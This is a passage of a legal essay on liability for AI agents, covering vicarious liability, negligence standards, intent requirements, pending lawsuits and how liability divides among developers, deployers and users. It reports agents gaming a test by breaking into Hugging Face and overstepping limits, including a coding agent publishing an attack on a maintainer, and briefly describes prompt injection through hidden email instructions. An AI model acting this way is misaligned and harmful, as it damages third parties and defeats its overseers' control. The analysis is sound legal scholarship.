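Vicarious liability would also change which projects go ahead. Under negligence, the firm with the payment agent owed nothing for the $5,000 of expected harm that remained after it spent $10,000 on safeguards. Under vicarious liability, it pays whenever the agent causes harm by doing something a careful person wouldn't have done. Suppose such acts account for four-fifths of the remaining harm. The firm then expects to pay $4,000 in damages, for a total cost of $14,000. It will drop a project worth $12,000 to it, as it would under strict liability.

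Courts would look at what the agent did rather than how closely staff watched it, although this would again give the firm a reason to keep poor logs.

### The English position

English courts probably won't treat an AI agent's act as the firm's act on their own, because the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view is that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system. Its July 2026 statement isn't binding, but judges are likely to consider it. As Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains, one party can be vicariously liable for another only if the other is itself liable for the harm. If an AI system causes harm and no human is at fault, the employer therefore isn't vicariously liable.

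According to the statement, some victims have another way to claim. A few relationships create a non-delegable duty, meaning that a party remains responsible for work it hands to others. Hospitals owe such a duty to their patients, and employers owe their staff a safe system of work. If an AI causes harm that the duty was meant to prevent, the hospital or employer is likely to be liable, even if it wasn't negligent in allowing the AI's use. Whittaker notes that an NHS trust can't escape liability by blaming a defect in the tool.

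For a patient, this is nearly as good as vicarious liability. But it doesn't help a stranger, such as a traveller stuck at a rental counter because another company's agent deleted the bookings.

Making the firm's duty non-delegable may not avoid the problem of defining negligence for an AI agent. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court listed the usual features of a non-delegable duty, and one of them is that the delegate was negligent in doing the delegated work. If the delegate is an AI agent, a court has to drop that requirement or decide what counts as negligence by a machine.

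### Detours and frolics by software

Software sometimes departs from its instructions, though not to run personal errands as an employee might. The law professor David Vladeck has warned that when a machine chooses its own course of action, the relation of agent and principal may break down. If so, the deployer would escape liability in the cases where a victim most needs someone to sue.

Yao tries to draw the line by classifying how a person and an AI system worked together. In tool use, the person controls each step, as with a search query. In joint planning, they divide the work. Usually the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the steps, as in the Davos case. The roles can also be reversed, as in *Mata v. Avianca*, where lawyers followed ChatGPT's lead and filed a brief citing court decisions it had made up. In drift, the agent replaces the goal without checking with anyone.

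A single incident can begin as joint planning and turn into drift, so Yao would have courts use the agent's logs to examine the particular step that caused the harm. They would ask four questions.

- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a recorded chain of subgoals or actions connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and permissions?
- Did the agent cross a high-risk line, for example by doing something irreversible, without asking for confirmation?

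In the Davos case, the sponsorship was an unauthorised means to an authorised end, so it counts as joint planning. Yao compares the user to a client who hires an independent contractor and isn't normally liable for the contractor's methods. Yao would instead hold liable the developer or deployer that gave the agent its powers without suitable limits. In drift, no chain links the user's goal to the harm. Yao calls this a "computational frolic", which ends the user's responsibility and leaves the developer strictly liable for a defective design.

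The classification is useful, but the conclusion about drift seems wrong for a firm that deploys an agent. An employer is not liable for an employee's frolic because the employee was pursuing private ends, and the victim can still sue the employee. Neither point holds for an AI agent, which has no private ends and no money to pay damages.

The comparison with contractors also gives firms an incentive to supervise their agents less. A firm that tells its agent to "increase sales" and doesn't supervise it controls the work less than one that specifies every step, so it looks more like a client and less like an employer. Yao partly addresses this by letting courts assign some of the fault to users who knowingly grant blanket authority.

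Huberman would ask whether the harm was a characteristic risk of the agent's task. The deployer of a self-driving car would be liable for its driving errors. But suppose a car experiments with saving energy, starts its engine in a closed garage to recharge the battery and kills someone with carbon monoxide. Huberman thinks this may fall outside the scope of deployment. This is a serious weakness in the test, because strange failures like this are a large part of why people worry about autonomous machines.

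Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, finds a similar gap when an agent goes online to buy party supplies, gets into an unrelated exchange with a stranger and defrauds them. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an employee's act falls outside the scope of employment if it is part of an independent course of conduct that the employee doesn't intend to serve any purpose of the employer. Ramakrishnan thinks a court would have to stretch the doctrine a long way to hold the user or developer liable.

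A real case from February 2026 looks easier. A software maintainer rejected code from an autonomous coding agent, which then wrote and published a personal attack on him. Its operator had reportedly let it find bugs, propose changes, respond to people and write a blog, and hadn't reviewed the post. Yao sees the agent as shifting towards drift when it began the attack, but the operator's liability would still depend on how much freedom they had knowingly given it.

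*Bushey* suggests a simpler answer. Someone who lets an agent publish a blog without an editor greatly increases the risk of harmful posts, just as someone who berths a ship full of sailors in a drydock increases the risk of drunken damage. Courts could treat harm as within the scope of deployment whenever the agent caused it using access the deployer provided. This would cover the fraud over party supplies if the agent used the firm's email account. It would also encourage deployers to limit agents' access, which is the easiest thing for them to limit. An agent that breaks out of its test environment and finds its own access would remain a hard case.

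The UK Taskforce reaches a similar result for defamation without using vicarious liability. It suggests that anyone who "participated in, or authorised" a publication counts as a publisher. A firm is more likely to count as one if it deliberately deploys AI to publish statements to the public in the course of business, or if it reviews the output by hand first. The second factor could lead firms to skip review to avoid liability.

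### What would a careless machine be?

Vicarious liability requires a wrong, even if the agent was plainly doing its job. Making the deployer pay for all the harm an agent causes would be a much stricter rule, and Huberman rejects it as foreign to tort law. So a court has to separate careless acts by an agent from blameless ones. Ramakrishnan calls the idea "artificial negligence" and doubts that courts can apply it consistently.

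Huberman supports judging an AI agent's act by the standard of a reasonable person doing the same task, using a comparison by the legal scholar Ryan Abbott. If a human crane operator and a computer operating a crane each misjudge where to put a steel frame and drop it on a passer-by, Abbott would judge them in the same way because the act and the injury are the same.

This works well for cranes and stop signs, but less well when machines and people make different mistakes. Imagine that clerks send 30 of every 10,000 payments to the wrong account, and that a careful clerk would have avoided only 10 of those errors. An AI agent misdirects 10 of every 10,000, but a careful clerk would have avoided all of them. The firm is liable for 10 errors either way, so switching to the agent saves it nothing in damages, even though the agent does a third as much harm.

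The human standard can also be too lenient. An agent that can compare a request with a million earlier ones might spot a fraud that would fool any clerk. If a court asks only what a careful clerk would have noticed, the firm has no reason to have the agent make that comparison. Abbott would base the standard on machines once they are safer than people and practical to use. The UK Taskforce already warns professionals that they could be liable for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have used it.

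A court could compare an agent's overall error rate with that of people doing the same work. The payment agent would pass easily, because it makes 10 errors where people make 30. But the 10 victims of its errors would get no compensation, and the firm would gain nothing by cutting the errors to 5.

Ramakrishnan adds that this comparison becomes circular as people come to rely on AI. If nearly all doctors use one model to diagnose a disease, their error rate is largely the model's error rate, so the model can never fall below the standard. Some tasks have no human equivalent to compare with. Ramakrishnan imagines a general assistant that runs a house and burns it down. No human butler controls the heating, locks, wiring and shopping at once, so it is hard to say how often a careful one would start a fire.

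**Other AI agents.** Comparing an agent with its competitors avoids that problem, but the court then has to choose the competitors, and Ramakrishnan sees no principled way to do so. They could be agents with the same underlying design, the same computing power or the same job. If one firm trained the model and another built the software around it, it is unclear why the second firm's work should affect the standard for the first.

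Another danger is that a whole industry will be careless. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, though few other tugs carried them. The judges could see that a radio was cheap and would have helped. But to say the same of a better AI agent, someone has to show how it would have worked, which brings back the expert evidence that vicarious liability was supposed to avoid.

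**Required safety features.** Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard would require four things. Before a high-risk act, the agent must describe what it plans to do and get confirmation. It must give the sources of its advice and show how uncertain that advice is. During long tasks, it must check that it is still pursuing the user's goal. Its developer or deployer must keep logs that nobody can secretly alter. Yao notes that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex already ask for approval before technically risky steps, but might not do so before legally risky ones, such as spending a lot of money or publishing claims about someone.

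A judge could apply this list fairly easily. But it tests how people designed the system, so it is closer to ordinary negligence than to vicarious liability. An agent with all four features can still delete the wrong database if a tired employee clicks "approve".

The reasonable person standard is probably still the best of these for most of what AI agents do today. Ramakrishnan's objections are strongest for a model that produces a diagnosis with no visible reasoning for a court to assess. An agent that works through files, payments and web pages leaves a record of its steps, and many of them have a human counterpart. Without a theory of how the model thinks, a court can still compare those steps with what a careful engineer would do, such as checking what is in a database before deleting it.

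But judging the agent's conduct can distract the court from the firm's. Ramakrishnan describes a model that tells someone a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. If the model made the answer up, it looks negligent. If it took the answer from a faulty database that its developer supplied, it may have behaved reasonably, and then there is no wrong to pass on to the developer, even though the developer's own conduct is worse in this case. The same problem could arise when a deployer gives a sensible agent an out-of-date list of drug doses.

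Vicarious liability can also favour the wrong precautions. Suppose a developer can train a model to refuse suspicious requests, or verify users' identities before letting them use a dangerous capability. Only the training makes the model behave more carefully, so a vicariously liable developer has some reason to prefer the training even if identity checks would prevent more harm. For these reasons, vicarious liability would have to work alongside negligence rather than replace it.

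### A rule that doesn't depend on care

Discrimination law avoids much of this trouble. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley, who is Black and over 40 and has anxiety and depression, argued that Workday's software for screening job applicants unlawfully disadvantaged people like him. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used the software and was rejected every time.

In July 2024 Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, let the main part of the case proceed. Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday a traditional part of their own job, rejecting some candidates and advancing others. If so, Workday could count as the employers' agent under federal discrimination statutes and be directly liable. The agent in this legal sense is the company, not its software. But Lin saw no good reason to distinguish between decisions by software and decisions by people, and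 warned that doing so could gut the discrimination laws.

In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. Neither ruling decided whether Workday had discriminated against anyone.

Lin dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated on purpose. The surviving claims concern disparate impact, which occurs when a practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. To assess that, a court compares outcomes between groups and doesn't have to set a standard of care for software or decide whether the software met it. Legislators could write similar rules for other harms they can define by their results, but it is hard to see how they could do so for every harm an AI agent might cause.

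### The case for leaving tort law mostly alone

Some scholars doubt that courts need the employee route. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that much of the literature treats AI as more exceptional than it is. On this view, AI agents are largely like traditional products, and existing law needs only targeted changes. It can be hard to prove that an AI system caused a loss, but courts have found ways to handle the same difficulty in medical cases, where the patient might not have recovered even without the doctor's mistake. Herbosch also suggests treating inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, like a bad batch of steel.

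Herbosch thinks the remaining difficulties mainly concern highly complex and opaque systems and systems that mostly benefit outsiders. The second group is a problem because a firm that pays for all the harm its agent does, but receives only part of the benefit, may keep a valuable agent off the market.

Herbosch's comparison with medicine is a good answer to the claim that AI makes causation impossible to prove. It is less helpful where causation is clear and the deployer was careful. The customer whose money went to the wrong account knows what happened, but still gets nothing under negligence law if the firm took reasonable care.

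Ramakrishnan also prefers negligence, but would make it easier for victims to use. Under the proposal, a victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless if the model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people may legitimately expect. This offers the main advantage of vicarious liability, which is that the victim can start from what the machine did. But the jury would still decide whether the developer took reasonable care, so a careful developer could win. The proposal therefore helps victims who lack evidence of carelessness more than it helps those harmed despite good precautions.

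Ramakrishnan concedes one advantage to vicarious liability. Suppose a user tells an agent to keep an online shop profitable, and it does so by defrauding a stranger. American negligence law generally gives no remedy for financial loss without injury or property damage unless the two sides had a special relationship, so even a grossly careless developer may owe the stranger nothing. If the agent's fraud counted as the developer's, the stranger could sue. Ramakrishnan would still rather extend the developer's duty of care, partly because a firm that tested the model badly or supplied bad training data may also deserve to pay, but is not plausibly the agent's principal.

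## Wrongs that require intent, when no human intended them

Theft requires a guilty state of mind as well as the taking, so a diner who walks out with a stranger's umbrella, believing it is their own, isn't a thief. Fraud usually requires that someone know a statement is false, or not care whether it is true, and want the victim to rely on it. Hacking requires that someone get into a computer on purpose.

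A company has no mind of its own, so American federal courts treat an employee's state of mind as the company's. A company is criminally liable if an employee commits a crime within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. When a sales manager lies to a customer to close a deal, both the lie and the manager's knowledge that it is false are attributed to the company.

Vicarious liability, or treating the AI agent as a tool, can make the agent's conduct count as the firm's. But that supplies only the false statement, not the intent that the wrong requires. If the agent deceives a customer and no human intended or knew of it, the firm has made a false statement that nobody in it knew to be false.

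Someone who tells an agent to break into a rival's server is as guilty as if they had typed the commands, because federal law also punishes anyone who wilfully causes another to commit the act. The intent requirement becomes a problem when a person wants something lawful and the agent picks an unlawful way to get it.

### Seven hundred agents and no human culprit

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking an OpenAI test of their hacking skills. The evaluation group METR investigated, with help from a researcher at Redwood Research. According to its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

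Many of the agents had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They still tried to get a passing score, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They identified the attack as outside their assignment but carried it out anyway.

If 700 employees had done the same, a prosecutor would have many people with criminal intent to charge. But here the agents came up with the plan, and the people who started the test had wanted them to attack practice targets.

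### Where a hacking claim stalls

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which allows prosecutions and private lawsuits. Its broadest offence covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. The table applies this offence to OpenAI.

| Element | What it requires | The Hugging Face breach |
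|---|---|---|
| Person | A human, a company or another legal entity | OpenAI qualifies, but its agents don't |
| Access | Getting into a computer | The agents got in, and a court could treat their access as OpenAI's |
| Intention | The defendant meant to get in | The claim stalls here unless someone at OpenAI meant the agents to do it |
| No authorisation | The owner hadn't allowed it | Hugging Face hadn't |
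| Information | The access yielded information | The agents allegedly obtained confidential data |
| Protected computer | A computer used in interstate commerce, which covers nearly anything online | Hugging Face's servers qualify |

The Act also contains two offences for damaging a computer that don't require intent to cause the damage. One requires only recklessness, and the other covers damage and loss that the defendant neither intended nor foresaw. But both apply only to someone who intentionally accessed the computer without authorisation.

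In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a self-copying program that spread much faster than he had expected and crashed computers across the United States. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 because he had meant the program to enter computers he had no right to use. The government didn't have to prove that he meant to crash them. Although Morris lost control of how much harm his program did, he chose the trespass himself, whereas in OpenAI's case the agents chose it.

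A victim who sues under the Act, usually after losing at least $5,000 within a year, has to prove the same violation, including the intent. The Act also rules out private claims for negligent software design, so a victim who thinks a developer carelessly built a dangerous agent has to rely on ordinary tort law.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes a complaint alleging that OpenAI took a compromised internal system offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, a few days before the attack. If staff understood by then what their agents had been doing, resuming the tests may have been reckless. That would not be enough for a prosecutor to prove an offence that requires intent, because recklessly risking a break-in is different from intending one.

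Courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. A manager who tells staff to stop reading the logs because of what they might find could meet that test, but one who simply never reads them probably wouldn't.

### The temptation to leave the means to the agent

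Suppose a sales director wants to know a competitor's prices. Telling an AI agent to "get into their server and copy the price list" is telling it to commit a crime. A capable agent told to "find out their prices by Friday, whatever it takes" may break into the same server, but there is much weaker evidence that the director intended it. If liability depends on what the human intended, the second instruction is legally safer for the director, and it may also trouble the director's conscience less.

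In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Nature, 2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues tested the part about conscience. In their main experiments, participants saw the result of a die roll and reported it. Higher reports earned them more money, so they could profit by lying. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had to delegate the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

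- **Rules.** The participant specified what the machine should report for each number on the die.
- **Examples.** The participant chose the data from which the machine would learn, and some of the data sets were more honest than others.
- **Goals.** The participant set a dial somewhere between maximum accuracy and maximum profit.

About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. About 75% were honest when they delegated by writing rules, which forced them to spell out any lie. Only 12% to 16% were honest when they delegated by setting goals. Choosing examples also led to more cheating than writing rules did. The pattern held when participants could choose whether to delegate.

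In further experiments, people wrote instructions in ordinary language for either a language model or another person to carry out. They didn't consistently ask the model to cheat more than the person. But when the instructions were fully dishonest, the models were much more likely than people to obey. Adding specific prohibitions made the models obey less often, but usually didn't stop them completely. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the models' behaviour may have changed more than people's.

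This is good evidence that vague delegation makes people less scrupulous. It is weaker evidence about the law, because the stakes were small and nobody in the game risked a lawsuit. Fear of prosecution might restrain a sales director who would cheat at dice. But a rule based on intent restrains people least where the experiment found the most cheating, since turning a dial towards profit looks much like ordinary business. A jury that would convict over a written rule to report every one as a six might hesitate over an instruction to maximise revenue.

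### Judging the humans by an objective standard

One solution is for courts to stop looking for an actual intention. Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that if liability depends on a state of mind that AI programs lack, people may be able to escape liability by using them. They propose that the law presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They also propose that where a wrong normally requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose, the people who design, maintain and use the program should instead have to act reasonably.

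In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the Supreme Court held that a state prosecuting someone for online threats must show that the speaker had some awareness of how threatening the words were. Without that protection, people might keep quiet for fear of misjudging what counts as a threat. Ayres and Balkin argue that this reason for requiring intent doesn't apply to a program, which has no liberty to protect and doesn't censor itself out of fear.

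Defamation is their main example. An American public figure who sues over a false statement has to show malice, meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. If a user asks a language model for a list of someone's crimes and the model makes them up, a court should, in their view, examine the conduct of the model's designers rather than ask whether the model was malicious. It should ask whether they took reasonable care in choosing training data, filtering output, testing and warning users. The ordinary rules still apply to the user, and someone who writes a prompt in order to produce defamatory material about a public figure acts with malice.

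For the Hugging Face breach, a court would have to decide whether OpenAI took reasonable care to contain agents that it was testing for their ability to hack. That is a much better question than whether anyone at the company meant to attack Hugging Face, because the answer depends on decisions the company made. The presumption about the agents' intentions adds little once the humans' liability depends on reasonable care.

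The drawback is that an intentional wrong becomes something close to negligence, so a careful firm can again avoid liability by replacing an employee with an AI agent. Ayres and Balkin hold that nobody should be able to lower their duty of care by making that switch, but their reasonableness test doesn't fully prevent it.

In 2023, Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner proposed a bill to drop the intent requirement for breaches of securities law involving AI, unless the defendant took reasonable steps to prevent them. A firm that took those steps would still escape liability. But if courts read the exception as a defence, the firm would have to prove it took them, which would help victims who can't see how the firm operates.

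### Taking the agent's own intention seriously

The premise that AI agents have no intentions was easier to accept in 2024 than it is now, because the agents in the OpenAI test left written reasoning about what they were doing and why. A court may not need to settle the philosophical question of whether they had intentions in the full human sense.

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues' 2024 paper, *The Reasons that Agents Act*, proposes a test for intent based on an agent's behaviour. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would have had no reason to act as it did had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. For example, a commuter who drives to work intends to get to the office, because they would have no reason to drive if they were going to be there anyway. Wearing down the tyres is a side effect, because they would still drive if the tyres were going to wear down anyway.

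If METR is right about the motive, the agents broke into Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked, which makes the access a chosen means and not an accident. Agents that already knew how it worked would have had little reason to attack. Researchers can test this by giving copies of an agent the information and running the task again, which no court can do with a human defendant.

This evidence is expensive to gather, though. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, used roughly $400,000 of computing credits and had about 1,300 transcripts. They still had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. Few victims could afford such an investigation, and none could carry one out without the developer's cooperation or a court order.

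Even if a court found that the agents meant to break in, it would still need a rule that attributes their intent to OpenAI. The federal rule for employees requires that the employee commit the crime at least partly to benefit the employer, and agents that cheat on their developer's test are arguably working against the developer. A deployer whose agent defrauds customers to raise profits would have a weaker defense, because the deployer keeps the money.

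### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a fix that covers only hacking. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that they had introduced a bill to make both operators (roughly what other proposals call deployers) and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable. MeriTalk describes one test for operators and another for developers.

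An operator would be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss. A bakery might tell its agent to find cheap flour, and the agent might break into a supplier's website. The bakery knowingly ran the agent, so its liability depends on whether the agent or the bakery has to be reckless. If the agent does, the bakery could be guilty of a crime it had no reason to expect, and a court would have to work out what recklessness means for software. If the bakery does, the owner is not liable unless they ignored a risk they knew about.

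The second reading is more sensible, and it fits Hawley's earlier plan, which targeted reckless deployment. But it brings back part of the original problem, because recklessness in criminal law normally requires awareness of the risk, and an operator who asks few questions will know about fewer of the risks.

The test for developers is better. A developer would be liable if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Nobody would have to prove that the developer knew of a particular attack. The phrase "had reason to know" also removes much of the benefit of skipping tests that would reveal what the agent can do.

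OpenAI would clearly meet the first half of this test, since it was measuring its agents' hacking ability at the time. So would most developers of leading models. The dispute would then be over whether the safeguards were reasonable, which they could be even if containment failed. This test is stricter than one based on the reckless design that Hawley had described beforehand, but a careful developer would still not be liable under it.

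The bill would also let the US attorney general and state attorneys general sue to block hacking or attempted hacking by operators and developers. It wouldn't cover fraud, defamation or any other wrong an agent might commit. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

### Why guilt should not be presumed

Criminal lawyers have a serious objection to this. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a scrap dealer took spent bomb casings from an Air Force range, believing nobody wanted them. The trial judge told the jury to presume criminal intent from the taking itself. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction because intent was part of the crime and the jury had to decide whether he had it. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the Court went further. It held that a judge may not constitutionally tell jurors that the law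 presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their actions, if the jurors might take that presumption as binding.

Ayres and Balkin's presumption is close to the one in *Sandstrom*, although it concerns the program's intent rather than the defendant's. They are right that a program has no liberty to lose, but the program won't be the defendant. An executive could be, and has as much liberty to lose as anyone else. Murphy said that the Senate bill would make the heads of big AI companies develop responsibly "or face prison time".

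Supporters can reply that American law already convicts some executives who never meant any harm. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president who had the authority to fix a rat problem in a food warehouse and didn't. His penalty was a $250 fine, so the case supports modest penalties for people who control a danger but gives little support for long prison sentences.

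The objection seems right about prison but mostly irrelevant to damages, since a court can make a firm pay without finding anyone guilty of hacking. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, made a similar argument at a Senate hearing on 30 September. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), he saw a place for criminal law but warned that the need to prove intent, a standard written for humans, could limit hacking statutes. He urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

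### The suits against OpenAI

Plaintiffs in two lawsuits are trying to hold OpenAI responsible under existing laws. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued in San Francisco on 29 September 2026. It argued that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

LASST relies on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone else to access one. It also invokes the state's ban on defendants blaming an AI's autonomy. The wording about causing access helps LASST, because OpenAI plainly set its agents running. The word "knowingly" is the obstacle, since even with the ban, LASST has to show that OpenAI knew, or persuade the court to treat the agents' knowledge as OpenAI's.

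The order LASST wants has the same gap. Bot Mutiny quotes a request to forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation. If agents broke in again without any human's knowledge, OpenAI could argue that it hadn't violated the order.

LASST also has to show that it suffered an injury, since it wasn't hacked itself. It says that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public. This argument has some chance, because the California Supreme Court accepted a similar one from a doctors' association in 2023. Hugging Face would be the natural plaintiff, but LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, decided to act after Hugging Face indicated that it wouldn't sue and Nvidia agreed to buy the company, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026).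 A liability rule deters little if victims choose not to sue. LASST isn't asking for damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", and in early October the case had barely begun.

Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI avoids the question of who meant to hack. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June, before the breach, under the state's consumer protection law and the law of public nuisance. Courts generally judge whether a practice is deceptive by its likely effect on consumers, so the state doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to deceive. Even the extra penalties for wilful violations can apply to a firm that didn't know its conduct was deceptive but should have.

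A federal judge returned the case to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). On 28 September Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction, citing the Hugging Face breach. The injunction would, among other things, bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. Uthmeier argues that the state only has to show it is likely to win, without separately proving irreparable harm (WPTV, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*). No ruling on the request had been reported by early December.

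Most of Florida's case concerns what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT and how the product affects children. Eight state attorneys general filed similar suits on 14 October, according to *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026). Consumer law applies most easily to an agent's misconduct when the company has promised customers that its product is safe. Hugging Face's complaint would be about a break-in and would not depend on any promise by OpenAI.

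## Dividing liability between developer, deployer and user

In the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI trained the model, built the agents and set them running, so there was only one company to hold liable. More often, a shop uses an agent that a second firm built on a third firm's model. If the agent harms a stranger while following a customer's instruction, a court has to decide which of them pays.

### The least-cost avoider

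In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed putting the loss from an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Economists now call this party the least-cost avoider.

Suppose sparks from a railway burn $3,000 of a farmer's hay every year. If a $500 guard would stop the sparks and moving the hay would cost the farmer $1,000, the railway should pay for the fires, because it will then fit the guard. If the guard costs $2,000, the farmer should bear the loss, because moving the hay is cheaper.

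The answer for an AI agent depends on what went wrong.

A criminal can hide instructions in an email, and an agent that reads the email may obey them because of a flaw in its model. Suppose 1,000 deployers run agents on the same model. The developer could train away most of the flaw for $2 million, or each deployer could build a filter for $5,000, for a total of $5 million. The developer is therefore the least-cost avoider. With only 100 deployers, the filters would cost $500,000 in total and the deployers would be the least-cost avoiders, but popular models have many more customers than that.

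A shop wants an agent to answer questions about deliveries, but gives it a password that also lets it delete orders. The shop, as deployer, looks like the least-cost avoider, because it could have issued a narrower password in a few minutes and the developer knows nothing about the shop's systems. But the developer could have made the agent ask before deleting anything, which might be cheaper than relying on thousands of shops to set their permissions correctly.

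A user recklessly tells an agent to get a refund from a hotel "whatever it takes", and the agent forges a receipt. The user could easily have prevented this by choosing different words. It is harder to say who else should pay if the user wants the agent to break the law. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports that speakers at a Congressional Internet Caucus event in October included such cases among those where liability may be difficult to establish.

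Many users couldn't pay for much of the harm they cause. Liability can still deter them, because a user with $2,000 in the bank has a good reason to take a precaution that costs nothing. But if that user were liable for a $100,000 fraud, the victim would be left at least $98,000 short, so a rule that picks the right party for deterrence can still leave victims largely uncompensated.

The test is also hard to apply in court. A judge would have to compare the costs of precautions that nobody took, and sometimes it is best for two parties to each take some precautions.

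### The case for the deployer

The deployer decides whether an agent should do the job. A developer can make its model safer, but it can't tell whether a particular hospital should let an agent order drugs. The deployer also keeps most of the profit from the job and is usually possible for a victim to find. The traveller at the rental counter knows the name of the rental company and could probably trace its booking firm, but may never learn which model the agent used.

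Holding the deployer liable can also put pressure on the developer, because deployers should then pay less for dangerous models. This works only if deployers can tell which models are safer.

American courts can already assign a firm somebody else's share of the fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case in which the jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% passed the 60% threshold at which Pennsylvania law let the victim collect the whole loss from the employer. A court that treated an AI agent like an employee could add the agent's share to the deployer's in the same way.

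The weakness of this position is that many deployers are small. A bakery that uses an agent to order flour can't inspect the model and has little influence over how the developer trains it. The bakery may also be unable to pay damages.

### The case for the developer

A developer can test a model before anyone uses it, protect every customer with one repair, and spread the cost of accidents across all of them. Justice Roger Traynor used this argument for making manufacturers strictly liable in *Escola v. Coca-Cola*, a 1944 California case about an exploding bottle. Nguyen and colleagues think the argument applies to most companies that train and deploy AI.

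The Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, has drafted a model state law that would treat the developer of a leading AI model as its manufacturer unless someone else substantially and unforeseeably altered it. Courts may already be moving in this direction. In *Garcia v. Character.AI*, a court let a product liability claim proceed against a chatbot's developer, according to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*.

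Christina Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, gives another reason to look beyond the user when assigning liability. An agent appears to work for its user, but the companies that design, build and market it, which Lee calls its shadow principals, have a lasting and mostly hidden influence on what it does. Their influence is extensive but incomplete, because the user still sets the task.

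A user might ask an agent for the best hotel under $200, not knowing that the developer may have trained it to favour hotels that pay commission. A human travel agent would generally have to disclose such an arrangement, and the law has remedies for a disloyal agent. But the law offers little help when the software isn't a legal agent and the user can't see that it also serves the developer. Lee thinks agency law lacks adequate tools for this situation, but would adapt it rather than abandon it.

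The House of Lords faced a similar question about a human worker in the English case *Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith* (1946). A harbour authority had hired out a crane and its driver to a firm of stevedores, and the driver carelessly injured a man. The Lords held the harbour authority liable because the stevedores could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane. A deployer likewise tells an agent what to do but often has little control over how the model does it.

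Lee's term covers the firm that builds an agent as well as the one that trains the model, but it leaves out some others who can influence the agent, such as a tool provider or a stranger who plants instructions on a web page.

Holding developers liable goes too far when it exempts everyone else. A second draft law from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make developers of leading models strictly liable for all catastrophic harm their models cause, and would exempt deployers and end users. If a power company gave an agent unlimited control of the grid and the agent caused a blackout, the company would owe nothing under this law, and the developer would have to pay for a decision it may not have known about.

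The same draft would hold a developer that publishes its model's weights strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later use. Anyone who has the weights can run and modify the model, so the developer can't limit access or stop a running agent. Its main precautions are to make the model safer before publishing the weights or not to publish them.

### The case for sharing

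Serious accidents often require more than one mistake. In the PocketOS deletion, the command the agent ran, the access it had and the cloud service's handling of backups all contributed. Changing any one of these might have prevented most of the damage.

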